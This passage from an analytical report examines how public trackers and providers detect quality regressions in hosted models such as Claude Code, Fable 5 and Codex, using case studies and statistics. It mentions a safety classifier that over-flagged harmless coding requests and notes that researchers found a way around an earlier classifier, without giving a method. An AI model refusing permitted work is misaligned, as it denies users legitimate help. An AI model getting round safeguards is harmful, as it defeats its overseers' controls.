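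Chen, Zaharia and Zou had the stronger argument about consequences for users. Software that relied on that prompt gave much worse results in June, regardless of what the model could still do. Their revised study also found that GPT-4 had become worse at following two instructions at once. Its success rate at adding commas or capitalizing letters changed by no more than 4 points when it did only one of them, but fell by 9.2 points when it had to do both. Many users would call that a loss of ability, even if a more careful prompt could restore the earlier performance.

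In slides from October 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor still saw no evidence of lost capability and said that slightly different prompts would bring the capability out. They had argued that capabilities come from pre-training, the long and expensive first stage of training, which companies don't repeat for an existing model, and that cheaper fine-tuning afterwards changes behavior. Their argument assumes that the provider runs the same pre-trained weights at the same precision. Kübler and colleagues tested 4-bit weights that lowered a model's accuracy by 1.7 points without any further training.

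A tester can investigate whether a model has lost an ability by writing a few alternative prompts at launch and trying them if the score falls. If one restores the score, the model still has the ability. If none does, the ability may be gone, or the tester may not have found the right prompt.

### Capability, default behavior and the product

Capability here means what the model can do with a good prompt, enough time to think and no safeguards. Its default behavior is what it does with an ordinary prompt and default settings. The product is what the customer receives after the harness and safeguards have been applied, and some of it may come from a different model. For example, when Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort in spring 2026, it changed the default behavior and the product, but the model could do as much at high effort as before.

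People who use a chat app need to know how the product performs when tested with plain prompts and default settings. A skill the model still has doesn't help them if it appears only with a prompt they would never think of writing.

A company buying access for its own software also needs a product score, measured with its own prompts and through the API it will use. It should ask for the refusal rate separately, because software can send a refused request to another model but usually can't recognize a bad answer. If the score falls, the company needs to know whether the model has become less capable, because its engineers may be able to fix a change in behavior by rewriting prompts, but they would need to look for another model if this one had lost an ability.

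Safety evaluators need to know what a model can do without its safeguards, since an attacker may get around them. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its report on testing them before release, gives an example. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5's safeguards pass cybersecurity requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, so it does about as well as Opus 4.8 on those tasks. Mythos 5, which lacks those safeguards, scores much higher on skills such as developing exploits. Anyone who tested only Fable 5 would badly underestimate what the underlying model can do. Evaluators also have to test the product to find out whether its safeguards work.

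### How refusals enter the score of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5's safeguards covered certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and about distillation, which means training another model on Fable 5's answers. A classifier, a smaller AI system, screened each request. Opus 4.8 answered flagged requests in Anthropic's apps, while API customers got a refusal unless they had chosen to have Opus 4.8 answer instead.

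Anthropic had said that such fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, whereas Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded them in roughly 8% of tasks. Both figures can be right, since Artificial Analysis asks many more science questions than most customers do. Its blended score of 64.9 measures the product rather than the underlying model. A programmer who rarely triggered the safeguards may have received a larger share of answers from the underlying model than that score reflects, and a biologist a much smaller share.

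Vals AI published its results twice, once counting Opus 4.8's answers and once marking every refusal wrong. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that counting Opus 4.8's answers gave a score of 93.18% and second place on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, while marking refusals wrong gave 55.56% and 94th place. The two methods differed by only 0.22 points on Vals AI's overall index. The testers behind Agents' Last Exam, a set of long computer tasks, reported a 22.8% pass rate on tasks that Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6% on those where Opus 4.8 took part. The two groups contained different tasks, so the gap may partly reflect a difference in difficulty.

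The choice matters even more to a tracker, because the provider can adjust its safeguards at any time. Suppose they start to flag an extra share *q* of the panel. Let *a* be the model's accuracy on those questions and *b* the fallback model's. The score then falls by

*q* × (*a* − *b*) if the fallback's answers count, or
*q* × *a* if refusals count as wrong.

The table applies this to invented figures. The model would get 60% right if it answered every question, the fallback model would get 50%, and the flagged questions are no harder than the rest.

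| How the tracker treats flagged questions | Score with 8% flagged | Score with 20% flagged | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts the fallback's answer | 59.2% | 58.0% | 1.2 |
| Counts a refusal as wrong | 55.2% | 48.0% | 7.2 |
| Leaves them out | 60.0% | 60.0% | 0 |

The model doesn't change in this example, but the second method lowers its score by 13 percent, enough to breach a 10 percent band. The first method lowers it by an amount few trackers could detect. Leaving the questions out keeps the score steady only because the example assumes they are of average difficulty.

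### What happened when the safeguards changed

On 12 June the US government placed export controls on Fable 5, and Anthropic withdrew it for all users. Anthropic restored access on 1 July with a new classifier, after Amazon researchers had found a way around the old one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) warned that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

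The company Mercor tested Fable 5 in June and again after the model returned. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reported a score of 54.8% on the company's software-engineering benchmark, APEX-SWE, roughly 10 points lower than in June.

| Benchmark | June | After the return |
|---|---|---|
| APEX-SWE: integration | 61.3% | 59.3% |
| APEX-SWE: observability | 69.7% | 50.3% |
| APEX-Agents | 43.6% | 43.3% |

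The observability tasks involve using a running system's records to find faults, which is the kind of debugging Anthropic had warned about. APEX-Agents covers professional office work. If the model itself had become less capable, its APEX-Agents score would probably have fallen too, so the classifier is much more likely to be the cause, as Mercor concluded.

The 19-point fall is a little surprising, though. Opus 4.8 scores 45.3% on APEX-SWE as a whole, about 20 points below Fable 5's June result. If the gap is similar on the observability tasks, either Opus 4.8 took over nearly all of them or something else also lowered the score, perhaps the switch from one model to another in the middle of a task.

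A tracker would have been right to report that the product had regressed, and many programmers would have wanted to know, but the model itself had very probably not become less capable. A tester could even have dismissed this fall under Nerf Bench's later rule that a fall must be broad, since the observability tasks accounted for about nine-tenths of it.

Changes to safeguards can also raise a score. On 7 August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Flagged biology requests now went to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8, a weaker model. A tracker with many biology questions could therefore have recorded an improvement under either of Vals AI's methods without any change to Fable 5 itself.

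A comparison from September gives some idea of how much safeguards lower scores on ordinary technical work. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Anthropic reported scores of 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0. It attributed the gap to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) notes a standard error of about two points for each score and concludes that the gap is real. The gap is about 1.8 standard errors of the difference, which is suggestive at best on its own. Anthropic's explanation strengthens the case that the gap is real, because the company knows which tasks triggered the safeguards.

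To separate the model's performance from the effect of its safeguards, a tracker has to record which model answered each question. Claude Code recorded a switch in a separate log, not in the answer, so a tester who saved only the answers would have missed it. With a record of which model answered, the tracker can publish the product score, the share of questions flagged, and a third score covering only the questions that Fable 5 itself answered both at launch and now. McNemar's test also works on this subset.

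This depends on the provider disclosing when a safeguard acts. At launch, Fable 5 also had hidden safeguards against some requests about developing advanced AI models. After protests, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguards visible. In a statement that Willison quoted, the company said flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and the API would give a reason for each refusal. Before that change, a tester who saw poor answers to questions about AI research could not have known whether a safeguard or the model was responsible.

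### Why a falling Arena rating is weak evidence

Some people use popularity ratings instead of a benchmark. On LM Arena, users write a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings. ClawdBytes, a technology news site, described a tool whose developer plots these ratings day by day and treats a downward slope between releases as a sign that the company has degraded its model.

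In the Elo system, which comes from chess, the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400))

A model rated 100 points above another has a 64% chance of beating it. This chance depends only on the gap, so it is the same for ratings of 1,500 and 1,400 as for 1,300 and 1,200, and someone has to choose the overall level of the ratings. One way is to fix the average rating of all models. Then, when a strong new model joins, every older model's rating drops, even though each still beats the others as often as before.

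A model's score can also fall because the voters change. If they come to prefer shorter answers or start bringing harder programming problems, a model that suited their earlier preferences and questions will lose more often, even if the model itself hasn't changed. A benchmark avoids this by keeping its questions and marking fixed.

The same ratings can also hide a real decline. Suppose a rating pools all of a model's votes since launch, and the model gets worse after 50,000 of them. After another 5,000 votes, fewer than a tenth of the total reflect the worse version, so a true fall of 50 points would show up as a fall of roughly 5.

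The tool draws one line for each company, following whichever of its models has the highest rating. It also merges versions that run at different levels of reasoning, so the line doesn't track one model under fixed conditions.

Votes would be more informative if the opponents could not change. Open-weight models could serve as fixed opponents, because outsiders can download them and run the same copies for years. If a hosted model's win rate fell against several such opponents, with the same prompts and similar voters, this would be decent evidence that its answers had become less appealing, though it wouldn't show that they had become less correct.

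### When users change and the model does not

Willison (2023), a programmer who writes about AI, doubted in July 2023 that GPT-4 was becoming less capable. He thought it more likely that people were noticing its flaws because the novelty had worn off. Narayanan and Kapoor reported that other skeptics favored a similar explanation. Neither they nor Willison tested it. Willison also complained that OpenAI published too little about its changes for anyone to build dependable software.

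The explanation is plausible and could work in two ways. One is that people give a model harder tasks as they come to trust it. If the model succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, a user whose share of hard tasks rises from 20% to 50% will see the success rate drop from 82% to 70%.

Luck can produce a steeper fall. Suppose many people try a model that solves 60% of their tasks, and those who see it solve at least four of their first five become enthusiasts. About a third will do so, and the model will have solved an average of 85% of the enthusiasts' first five tasks. It solves 60% of their later tasks, so the people who praised it most at launch are the ones likely to feel let down. They are comparing later results with a baseline that was too high, as a tracker does when its launch run was lucky.

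Complaints can still be about real faults. Anthropic confirmed faults behind the complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026, and OpenAI did the same for Codex that September.

If enthusiasm wears off with use, people who first try a model three months after release should be as impressed as the early users were, then become disappointed a few weeks later. If the provider changed something, new and experienced users should both notice a difference at about the same date. Counting complaints won't show which explanation is right, because people read one another's posts and may repeat what they read.

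A blind comparison would be better. The tester saves the model's answers to several hundred ordinary prompts at launch and collects new answers to the same prompts when complaints begin. Users then see both answers in random order and choose one, without knowing which is older. If only their expectations have changed, they should pick the launch answer about half the time. With one vote on each of 400 prompts, a share above about 54% for the launch answers would be unlikely to arise by chance. The comparison would also pick up changes in tone and clarity that exam questions miss, as long as the saved prompts resemble what people now ask.

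## What trackers have caught and missed

Outsiders seldom know when a hosted model got worse, so they can seldom check whether a tracker was right. They can check when the provider later admits a fault and gives its cause and dates, and sometimes the share of requests affected. Anyone can then compare those details with the trackers' results from the same days. Such a fault serves as an unplanned version of LiveNerf's positive controls.

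The cases aren't a fair sample. Companies have mostly admitted faults after many users complained, so the list probably leaves out faults that few people noticed.

### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

Anthropic's postmortem of September 2025 described three faults in the systems that run its models. They overlapped in time and affected different models.

| Fault | Models | Dates in 2025 | Share of requests |
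|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for a longer context | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; first fix on 4 September | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Wrongly configured chips favored unlikely tokens | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August – 2 September (Opus until 28 August) | Not given |
| A compiler bug corrupted the choice of the next token | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | From 26 August; removed on 4 September (Haiku) and 12 September (Opus 3) | Not given |

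The routing fault stayed small for more than three weeks. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and the worst hour came on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some were affected much more than others because the routing was "sticky", meaning that after one request went to a wrong server, the follow-ups tended to go there too.

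Customers who reached Claude through other companies' clouds saw far less of this. Affected requests peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. A tester could have run a well-designed benchmark on Bedrock throughout August without detecting the problem.

The fault in the chips' configuration sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code. The compiler bug was harder to diagnose. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most likely next tokens, and for some batch sizes it returned completely wrong results. A workaround from December 2024 had accidentally hidden this until Anthropic's engineers removed it, believing they had fixed the underlying problem. After that, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

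Anthropic admitted the faults in stages. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, quoted its first notice on 30 August, in which the company said Opus 4.1 had given worse answers to some requests for 56.5 hours. He found this notable because complaints that a model has got worse often turn out to be unfounded. Anthropic's status page *Model output quality* (2025) acknowledged the Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 faults on 9 September, 35 days after the first one began. It added Opus 3 on 12 September, and Anthropic published the full postmortem on 17 September.

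Anthropic wrote that its own evaluations did not capture the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from a single mistake. It also said it had relied too much on noisy evaluations. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine server change. Privacy rules slowed the search because engineers could not freely read the affected conversations.

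Anthropic promised to make its evaluations more sensitive and to run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. Running them there matters because a test on a correctly configured server would never have shown the routing fault.

### How a partial fault disappears in the average

Suppose a request sent to the wrong server was 20 percentage points less likely to get a correct answer. (Anthropic published no such figure.) A benchmark averages affected and unaffected requests, so with 16% of requests affected, its score would fall by only 0.16 × 20, or 3.2 points.

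The table shows how many questions a tracker would need for an 80% chance of detecting the fall, with a 5% false alarm rate. The counts come from the panel size formula in the section on the 10 percent threshold, assuming that 24% of answers flip when nothing has changed and that each question takes one request.

| Share of requests affected | Fall in the average score (points) | Questions needed |
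|---|---|---|
| All | 20 | about 40 |
| 16%, the worst hour | 3.2 | about 1,450 |
| 0.8%, early August | 0.16 | about 580,000 |
| 0.18%, the peak on Bedrock | 0.036 | over 11 million |

No public tracker could have found the fault in early August from its accuracy score, and a 10 percent band would have done even worse. For a model that launched at 60%, the score would have to fall 6 points to reach the edge of that band. A fault affecting 16% of requests would have to lower accuracy on those requests by 37.5 points to do that. A fault affecting 0.8% of requests could never trigger the alarm, because the score would fall by less than half a point even if every affected answer were wrong.

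A coding agent can make dozens of requests for one task, so a fault could affect a much larger share of tasks than of requests. If each request independently had a 16% chance of hitting the fault, a task of ten requests would have an 82.5% chance of hitting it at least once. The agent might still recover from one bad step.

Sticky routing has the opposite effect, concentrating the damage in fewer tasks and affecting each one more. If a tester's whole run stuck to a wrong server, the score that day would fall by the full 20 points, while a tester on a correct server would see no change. Two properly run trackers could therefore report completely different results for the same afternoon, as users did. Spreading the panel over several accounts and hours would bring each tracker's result closer to the average, but it would also shrink the fall.

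Some faults are easier to detect by searching answers for a visible symptom than by counting wrong answers. Suppose one English answer in 1,000 contained stray Thai characters, and a healthy model never produced any. A tracker would need to search about 3,000 saved answers for a 95% chance of finding at least one with Thai characters. If the same fault made the affected answers 20 points less accurate, detecting it from the overall score would take about 37 million questions. Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters to its release process.

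### IsItNerfed and 29 August

The public tracker IsItNerfed reported that Claude Code's failure rate doubled on 29 August, the day of the change to Anthropic's servers. Anthropic did not acknowledge any fault in Sonnet 4 until more than a week later. The tracker passed a fairly demanding test by identifying the right day without information about the change.

The size of the jump is harder to explain. Even in its worst hour, two days after the jump, the fault hit only 16% of tasks. If it ruined all of them, it would raise a normal failure rate of *f* by 0.16 × (1 − *f*), which is enough to double the rate only if *f* is at most about 14%. With a more typical failure rate of 30%, the fault would have to ruin 43% of the tasks that the model would otherwise have completed.

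This difficulty has several possible explanations. Sticky routing may have kept IsItNerfed's tests on the wrong servers for much of the day. Each task may also have taken many requests, and the wrongly configured chips were affecting Sonnet 4 at the same time. The day's result may also have been partly luck. With 20 tasks, a rise from 4 failures to 8 is only 1.4 standard errors, so the strength of the doubling as evidence depends heavily on the number of tasks.

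Even so, this is the best match between a public tracker's alarm and a fault the provider admitted. The alarm is credible mainly because its date matches the fault described in Anthropic's postmortem. Without the postmortem, a one-day doubling would have looked much like any other noisy reading.

### OpenAI's search for a fault in Codex

Complaints about OpenAI's coding tool Codex grew in the weeks around the launch of the model GPT-5-Codex on 15 September 2025. OpenAI's usage and main product metrics showed nothing wrong, but the company assigned a team to spend a week proposing causes and testing them one by one. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reported on 31 October that the team had found several small faults but no single large one that would explain a steady decline.

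When OpenAI ran evaluations on each type of machine, some older hardware gave slightly worse results. A statistical model of which users kept coming back gave this finding some support, and OpenAI removed the machines. Tibo did not say what share of requests the removed machines had handled.

A bug in the software that constrains the model's output sometimes made the model switch languages mid-sentence. The team estimated that this happened in less than 0.25% of sessions. As with the stray Thai characters at Anthropic, someone looking for this symptom could have found it in a sample of about a thousand sessions, but the bug would have barely changed a benchmark score.

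The team also looked at compaction, in which Codex summarizes a long conversation and continues from the summary when the model is running out of context space. The team's evaluations confirmed that results got worse with each compaction in a session, and a growing share of sessions were using it. Users could therefore have had worse results on average even if sessions with and without compaction each worked as well as before. A benchmark of short tasks would never trigger compaction, and a fixed panel would not reflect the growth in long sessions.

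The inquiry also ruled out several possible causes. The team found no regression when it evaluated successive versions of the command-line tool, two months of changes to the prompts, and web search. It also compared the exact tokens that reached the model across several months of software versions and found two extra line breaks around the description of its tools, which it judged harmless. Outside trackers could not have made that comparison, but they can repeat the tests of old and new versions of the tool as long as the old versions still work.

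The search was thorough, but it missed another fault, which the developer johnzfitch traced in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* to a security feature that ran whenever the command-line tool started. The feature had shipped on 1 October 2025, before the inquiry began. johnzfitch reported the fault on 8 January 2026, with its cause, steps to reproduce it and benchmark results, and OpenAI's developers had a fix the next day.

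That fault was in software on the user's computer. A tracker that had frozen its copy of Codex in September would never have installed the faulty version, while one that used the newest version might have run with the fault for three months. Its score would have fallen only if its tasks used whatever the security feature had disturbed.

### MarginLab's four points

MarginLab, which describes itself as independent of the model providers, built its tracker in response to Anthropic's 2025 postmortem. Each day it runs 50 tasks from the programming benchmark SWE-Bench-Pro through Claude Code. In late January 2026 it reported that the pass rate had fallen from 58% to 54% over 655 evaluations, and labeled the fall statistically significant.

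On Hacker News, Thariq, a member of the Claude Code team, thanked users for the report. He said that a harness fault entered Claude Code on 26 January and that Anthropic rolled it back on 28 January, "as soon as we found it". He didn't say what caused the fault or what share of users it affected. The arithmetic doesn't support the conclusion that the tracker caught the fault, though many readers could easily have drawn it.

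At 50 tasks a day, 655 evaluations are about 13 daily runs. Two bad days would lower the average of those runs by 4 points only if each scored roughly 32%, about 26 points below normal. MarginLab's own daily threshold was about 14 points, so both days would clearly have triggered alarms. If the average had covered 30 full days, each bad day would have had to score 60 points below normal, which is impossible because the normal score was 58%. A commenter on the thread mentioned a score of 50%, presumably for one day. Two days like that would account for about 1.2 of the 4 points.

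Most of the reported decline must therefore have come from something else, possibly chance. MarginLab treated each attempt as an independent coin toss and drew a 95% confidence interval around the pass rate. Several commenters in the thread, as copied on frontpage, objected that this ignored the error in the 58% baseline. The table shows the evidence recalculated for different baseline sizes.

| Evaluations behind the 58% | Standard error of the difference (points) | p (change in either direction) |
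|---|---|---|
| Treated as exact | 1.9 | 0.04 |
| 655 | 2.7 | 0.14 |
| 350, one week | 3.3 | 0.22 |
| 50, one day | 7.2 | 0.58 |

The fall is significant at the usual 5% level only if the baseline rests on more than 5,000 evaluations, or over three months of daily runs. MarginLab's graph began on 8 January. One commenter asked whether that starting point was unusually high, since the model it tested, Opus 4.5, had come out in November.

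If MarginLab ran the same 50 tasks every day, the coin-toss formula overstates the noise, because some tasks succeed or fail almost every time. The critics did not make this argument, which favors MarginLab. On Wang's typical curve, the variance is about half of what the formula gives. With two sets of 655 evaluations, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.9 points, and p would return to 0.04. The errors from ignoring the baseline's noise and the tasks' stability would roughly cancel out. Anyone with the results for each task could settle the question with the sign-reversing test that Kübler and colleagues use for repeated runs. The two percentages alone show that a decline is possible but don't prove it.

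MarginLab also looked for changes over a day, a week and a month, which gave it three chances to find a significant result each time it updated the page.

#### A bigger test, and its price

Ofir Press, a co-creator of the original SWE-bench benchmark, thought the sample was too small. He suggested running 300 tasks five or ten times a day and averaging the results. He also pointed out that random events such as overloaded servers could change the score. By the coin-toss formula, five runs of 300 tasks would reduce the standard error for one day from about 7 points to 1.3. But at the $2 to $3 per task that MarginLab's developer estimated for API access, those runs would cost $3,000 to $4,500 a day.

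Another commenter replied that such a tracker should measure a decline caused by overloaded servers. This is a fair point if the overload makes the model's answers worse, but less so if it only makes calls fail, as with ModelRegression's timeouts. Several runs a day, as Press suggested, would help in either case by showing whether the low scores came at busy hours.

MarginLab's developer agreed on Hacker News that the daily figures were weak, saying that the intervals were "quite large and not super useful" and that weekly totals were more sensitive. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* reports that the tracker later displayed a threshold for each sample size. The last two columns of this table give the coin-toss formula's thresholds at a 56% pass rate.

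| Evaluations | MarginLab's threshold (points) | Calculated, exact baseline | Calculated, baseline of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (a day) | 13.8 | 13.8 | 19.5 |
| 350 (a week) | 4.8 | 5.2 | 7.4 |
| 1,400 (four weeks) | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3.7 |

The daily threshold matches a test that treats the baseline as exact. The other two are slightly lower than even that test would justify, though a different method of calculation might explain the gap. If the baseline sample were no larger than the new one, all three thresholds would be too low.

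A fault lasting two days gives MarginLab about 100 evaluations, too few to detect a fall of much less than 10 points, even with a perfect baseline. Anthropic rolled back the January fault on 28 January, the day before the date on MarginLab's page, so it probably found the fault some other way. The tracker's report did lead the company to mention the fault in public. Thariq said, when asked, that Anthropic did test for such declines internally but that harnesses were hard to evaluate, and that the team had added tests to catch this one.

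### Claude Code in spring 2026

The next wave of complaints lasted longer. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, Anthropic traced them to three changes, none of which affected the API. Anthropic did not say what share of requests each change affected.

| Change | In force in 2026 | Models | What a test needs to meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March – 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Claude Code's default settings |
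| Earlier reasoning deleted on every turn | 26 March – 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | A session that resumes after more than an hour's pause |
| Instruction to write less | 16 – 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | The current version of Claude Code |

Anthropic deliberately lowered the default effort, and Claude Code displayed a notice about it. In the company's tests, medium effort had given slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits, which Anthropic later called "the wrong tradeoff". Most users kept the new default, so this change probably reached more people than the other two.

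The chance of detecting the change with 50 tasks a day depends on the size of the fall. LiveNerf measured a fall of about 4 points when it lowered Opus 5.5 from high to medium, with a standard error almost as large. If the true fall on MarginLab's tasks was also 4 points, MarginLab's 34 daily runs would have had about an even chance of detecting it against a baseline of 1,000 evaluations. By the end of those runs, the change would have been in force for more than a month.

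The reasoning was deleted because of an attempt to save money. Claude Code was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for over an hour. The bug made it clear the reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. As the model kept working, it had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw it repeat itself and forget things. Anthropic believes the bug also made users reach their usage limits sooner, because the system had to keep processing text that would otherwise have been stored.

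No ordinary benchmark would have triggered this bug, however many tasks it had. The bug appeared only after a user had left a session idle for a while, and a benchmark starts each task afresh and works on it without a break. Anthropic missed the bug for the same reason. The change had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and two unrelated experiments at the company made the bug harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

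The instruction to be brief capped text between tool calls at 25 words and final answers at 100, unless a task needed more. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks without seeing a regression. During the investigation, its engineers removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. One bad result among many could be luck, but luck is less likely when two models show the same drop. A public tracker would have been unlikely to detect it. MarginLab's runs produce 200 evaluations in four days, and with that many, a 3-point fall would be statistically significant only about one time in seven.

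Anthropic says that neither its evaluations nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problems at first. It has since promised to have more employees use the same build as customers, and to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt.

MarginLab's scores for March and April would be the best test of a public tracker so far, because it used Claude Code itself and was already testing routinely, but we lack evidence of what those scores showed. In its account, Anthropic credits users who sent feedback or posted examples that others could reproduce, and mentions no tracker.

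#### An audit of one user's logs

The most detailed outside evidence came from a user's own records. According to rentierdigital's *Claude Code Was Broken for 6 Weeks*, an AI director at the chip company AMD filed an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code sessions on 2 April, 21 days before Anthropic's admission. The analysis showed the 67% drop in reasoning depth. Okoth reports that it also showed a fall in the number of files Claude Code read for each edit, from 6.6 to 2.0.

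Unlike a benchmark, watching behavior in this way covers long, interrupted sessions like those where the deleted-reasoning bug appeared, and it yields thousands of observations at no extra cost. But the work isn't held constant. If a team moves from exploring an unfamiliar program to making small repairs, the number of files read per edit will fall even if the model is the same.

The audit also put the drop in reasoning by late February, before the earliest of Anthropic's three changes took effect on 4 March. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, replying to a detailed complaint about the February updates in Hacker News' *Issue*, said that one of them hid the model's thinking from the screen without reducing it. That might have distorted some estimates of how much the model thought, depending on how they were made, but it would not explain why the model read fewer files. Another February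 change, which let the model decide how long to think, might explain both the drop in reasoning and the fewer files read. Anthropic's postmortem therefore confirms that users had grounds for complaint in March and April, but leaves the February decline unresolved.

### BridgeBench's alarm in the same weeks

BridgeMind claimed during this period that Opus 4.6 had been "nerfed", but Calcraft showed that BridgeMind had compared a run of 6 tasks with one of 30, so the claim's timing alone doesn't make it a success.

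If each task counts as one right-or-wrong result, the standard error of the difference between such small samples is about 20 points, so the headline fall of 15 points could easily be due to chance. BridgeMind also described the result as a 98% surge in hallucinations, but relative changes look large when the starting error rate is small. The published accuracies imply that the error rate rose from 16.7% to 31.7%, an increase of 90%. On the six shared tasks, it rose from 12.4% to 14.6%, an increase of 18%.

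The timing doesn't support BridgeMind's claim either. Okoth's article is dated 13 April, and the post said that the retest had taken place "today" and the earlier test "last week". By 10 April, Anthropic had restored the high effort setting and fixed the fault that deleted reasoning, and it did not add the instruction to write less until 16 April. If the retest took place between those dates, none of the three faults was active. The earlier, higher score may have come from days when two of them were active. If BridgeBench used the API directly, the faults would not have affected either run.

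### Alarms and complaints with no admitted fault

In August 2024, users complained that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had got worse. In a statement that Willison quoted, Anthropic said that its initial investigation had found no widespread issues and that it had changed neither the model nor the systems that ran it. No outside tracker had a launch-day baseline, so nobody could check either claim.

Users can perceive improvements that don't exist. In the thread about MarginLab, copied on frontpage, a developer of a consumer product built on language models described announcing changes that, by mistake, had never gone live. Users immediately praised the return of the "missing" performance. This is one developer's recollection, but it suggests a more careful test, in which a company announces a repair on a random day without making one and measures how much complaints fall. The same developer added that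 real faults in the harness were hard to find because reports of them looked just like the complaints that came in all the time.

Trackers have also raised alarms for which no provider has admitted a cause. Brown reported in *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days* that Claude Code's pass rate on SWE-Bench-Pro fell from about 65% to 52% while Codex's stayed flat. Brown sells access to models, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. The steady Codex score is a useful control, because a slow computer or broken tasks would probably have lowered both scores.

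If the two percentages are from single days of 50 tasks each, the 13-point fall is only 1.3 standard errors. If they are weekly averages, it is about 3.5, which chance would rarely produce. Even a real fall might not come from the model, since Claude Code's software and default settings can change several times in 95 days. Showing a regression in one model would require splitting Brown's series by software version and model.

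The earlier part of MarginLab's January decline might be a false alarm, a harmless change or a fault that the provider never disclosed, and an outsider usually can't tell which. The same is true of each of the 37 suspected changes that log probability tracking found in 2025, none of which a provider confirmed.

The absence of an alarm is just as hard to interpret. LiveNerf found no significant fall in Opus 5.5's performance, and AI Stupid Level (2026) had detected no sustained decline in Sonnet 4.6 by 8 November. Anthropic has admitted no fault that contradicts either result, but admissions often come late. The company took 35 days to acknowledge the routing fault of August 2025 and 50 days to explain the lower effort setting of March 2026. The Codex fault that johnzfitch found went unreported for 99 days. OpenAI was quicker with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, confirming three faults nine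 days after launch.

These cases are too few and too selective to give a detection rate or a false-alarm rate for any tracker. Calculating a detection rate would require the scores of every tracker running during each admitted fault, including those that missed it. A false-alarm rate would require data from periods when the model was known to be unchanged, and only the provider can identify those periods.

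| Fault | Alarm | Cases | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted | Yes | IsItNerfed, August 2025; MarginLab, January 2026; BridgeBench, April 2026 | IsItNerfed's alarm fits the date of the fault. MarginLab's overlaps with a two-day fault that cannot explain the decline. BridgeBench compared different tasks. |
| Admitted | No | Anthropic's own evaluations in 2025 and 2026; OpenAI's usual product measures in autumn 2025 | Good for the companies' internal tests, by their own account. Lacking for public trackers, above all for Claude Code in March and April 2026. |
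| None admitted | Yes | Brown's series; MarginLab before 26 January; the 37 log probability changes | Lacking, because nobody outside the companies can separate false alarms from undisclosed faults. |
| None admitted | No | LiveNerf and AI Stupid Level, autumn 2026 | Fair against a large, lasting fall. Lacking for small faults and for those that affect few requests. |
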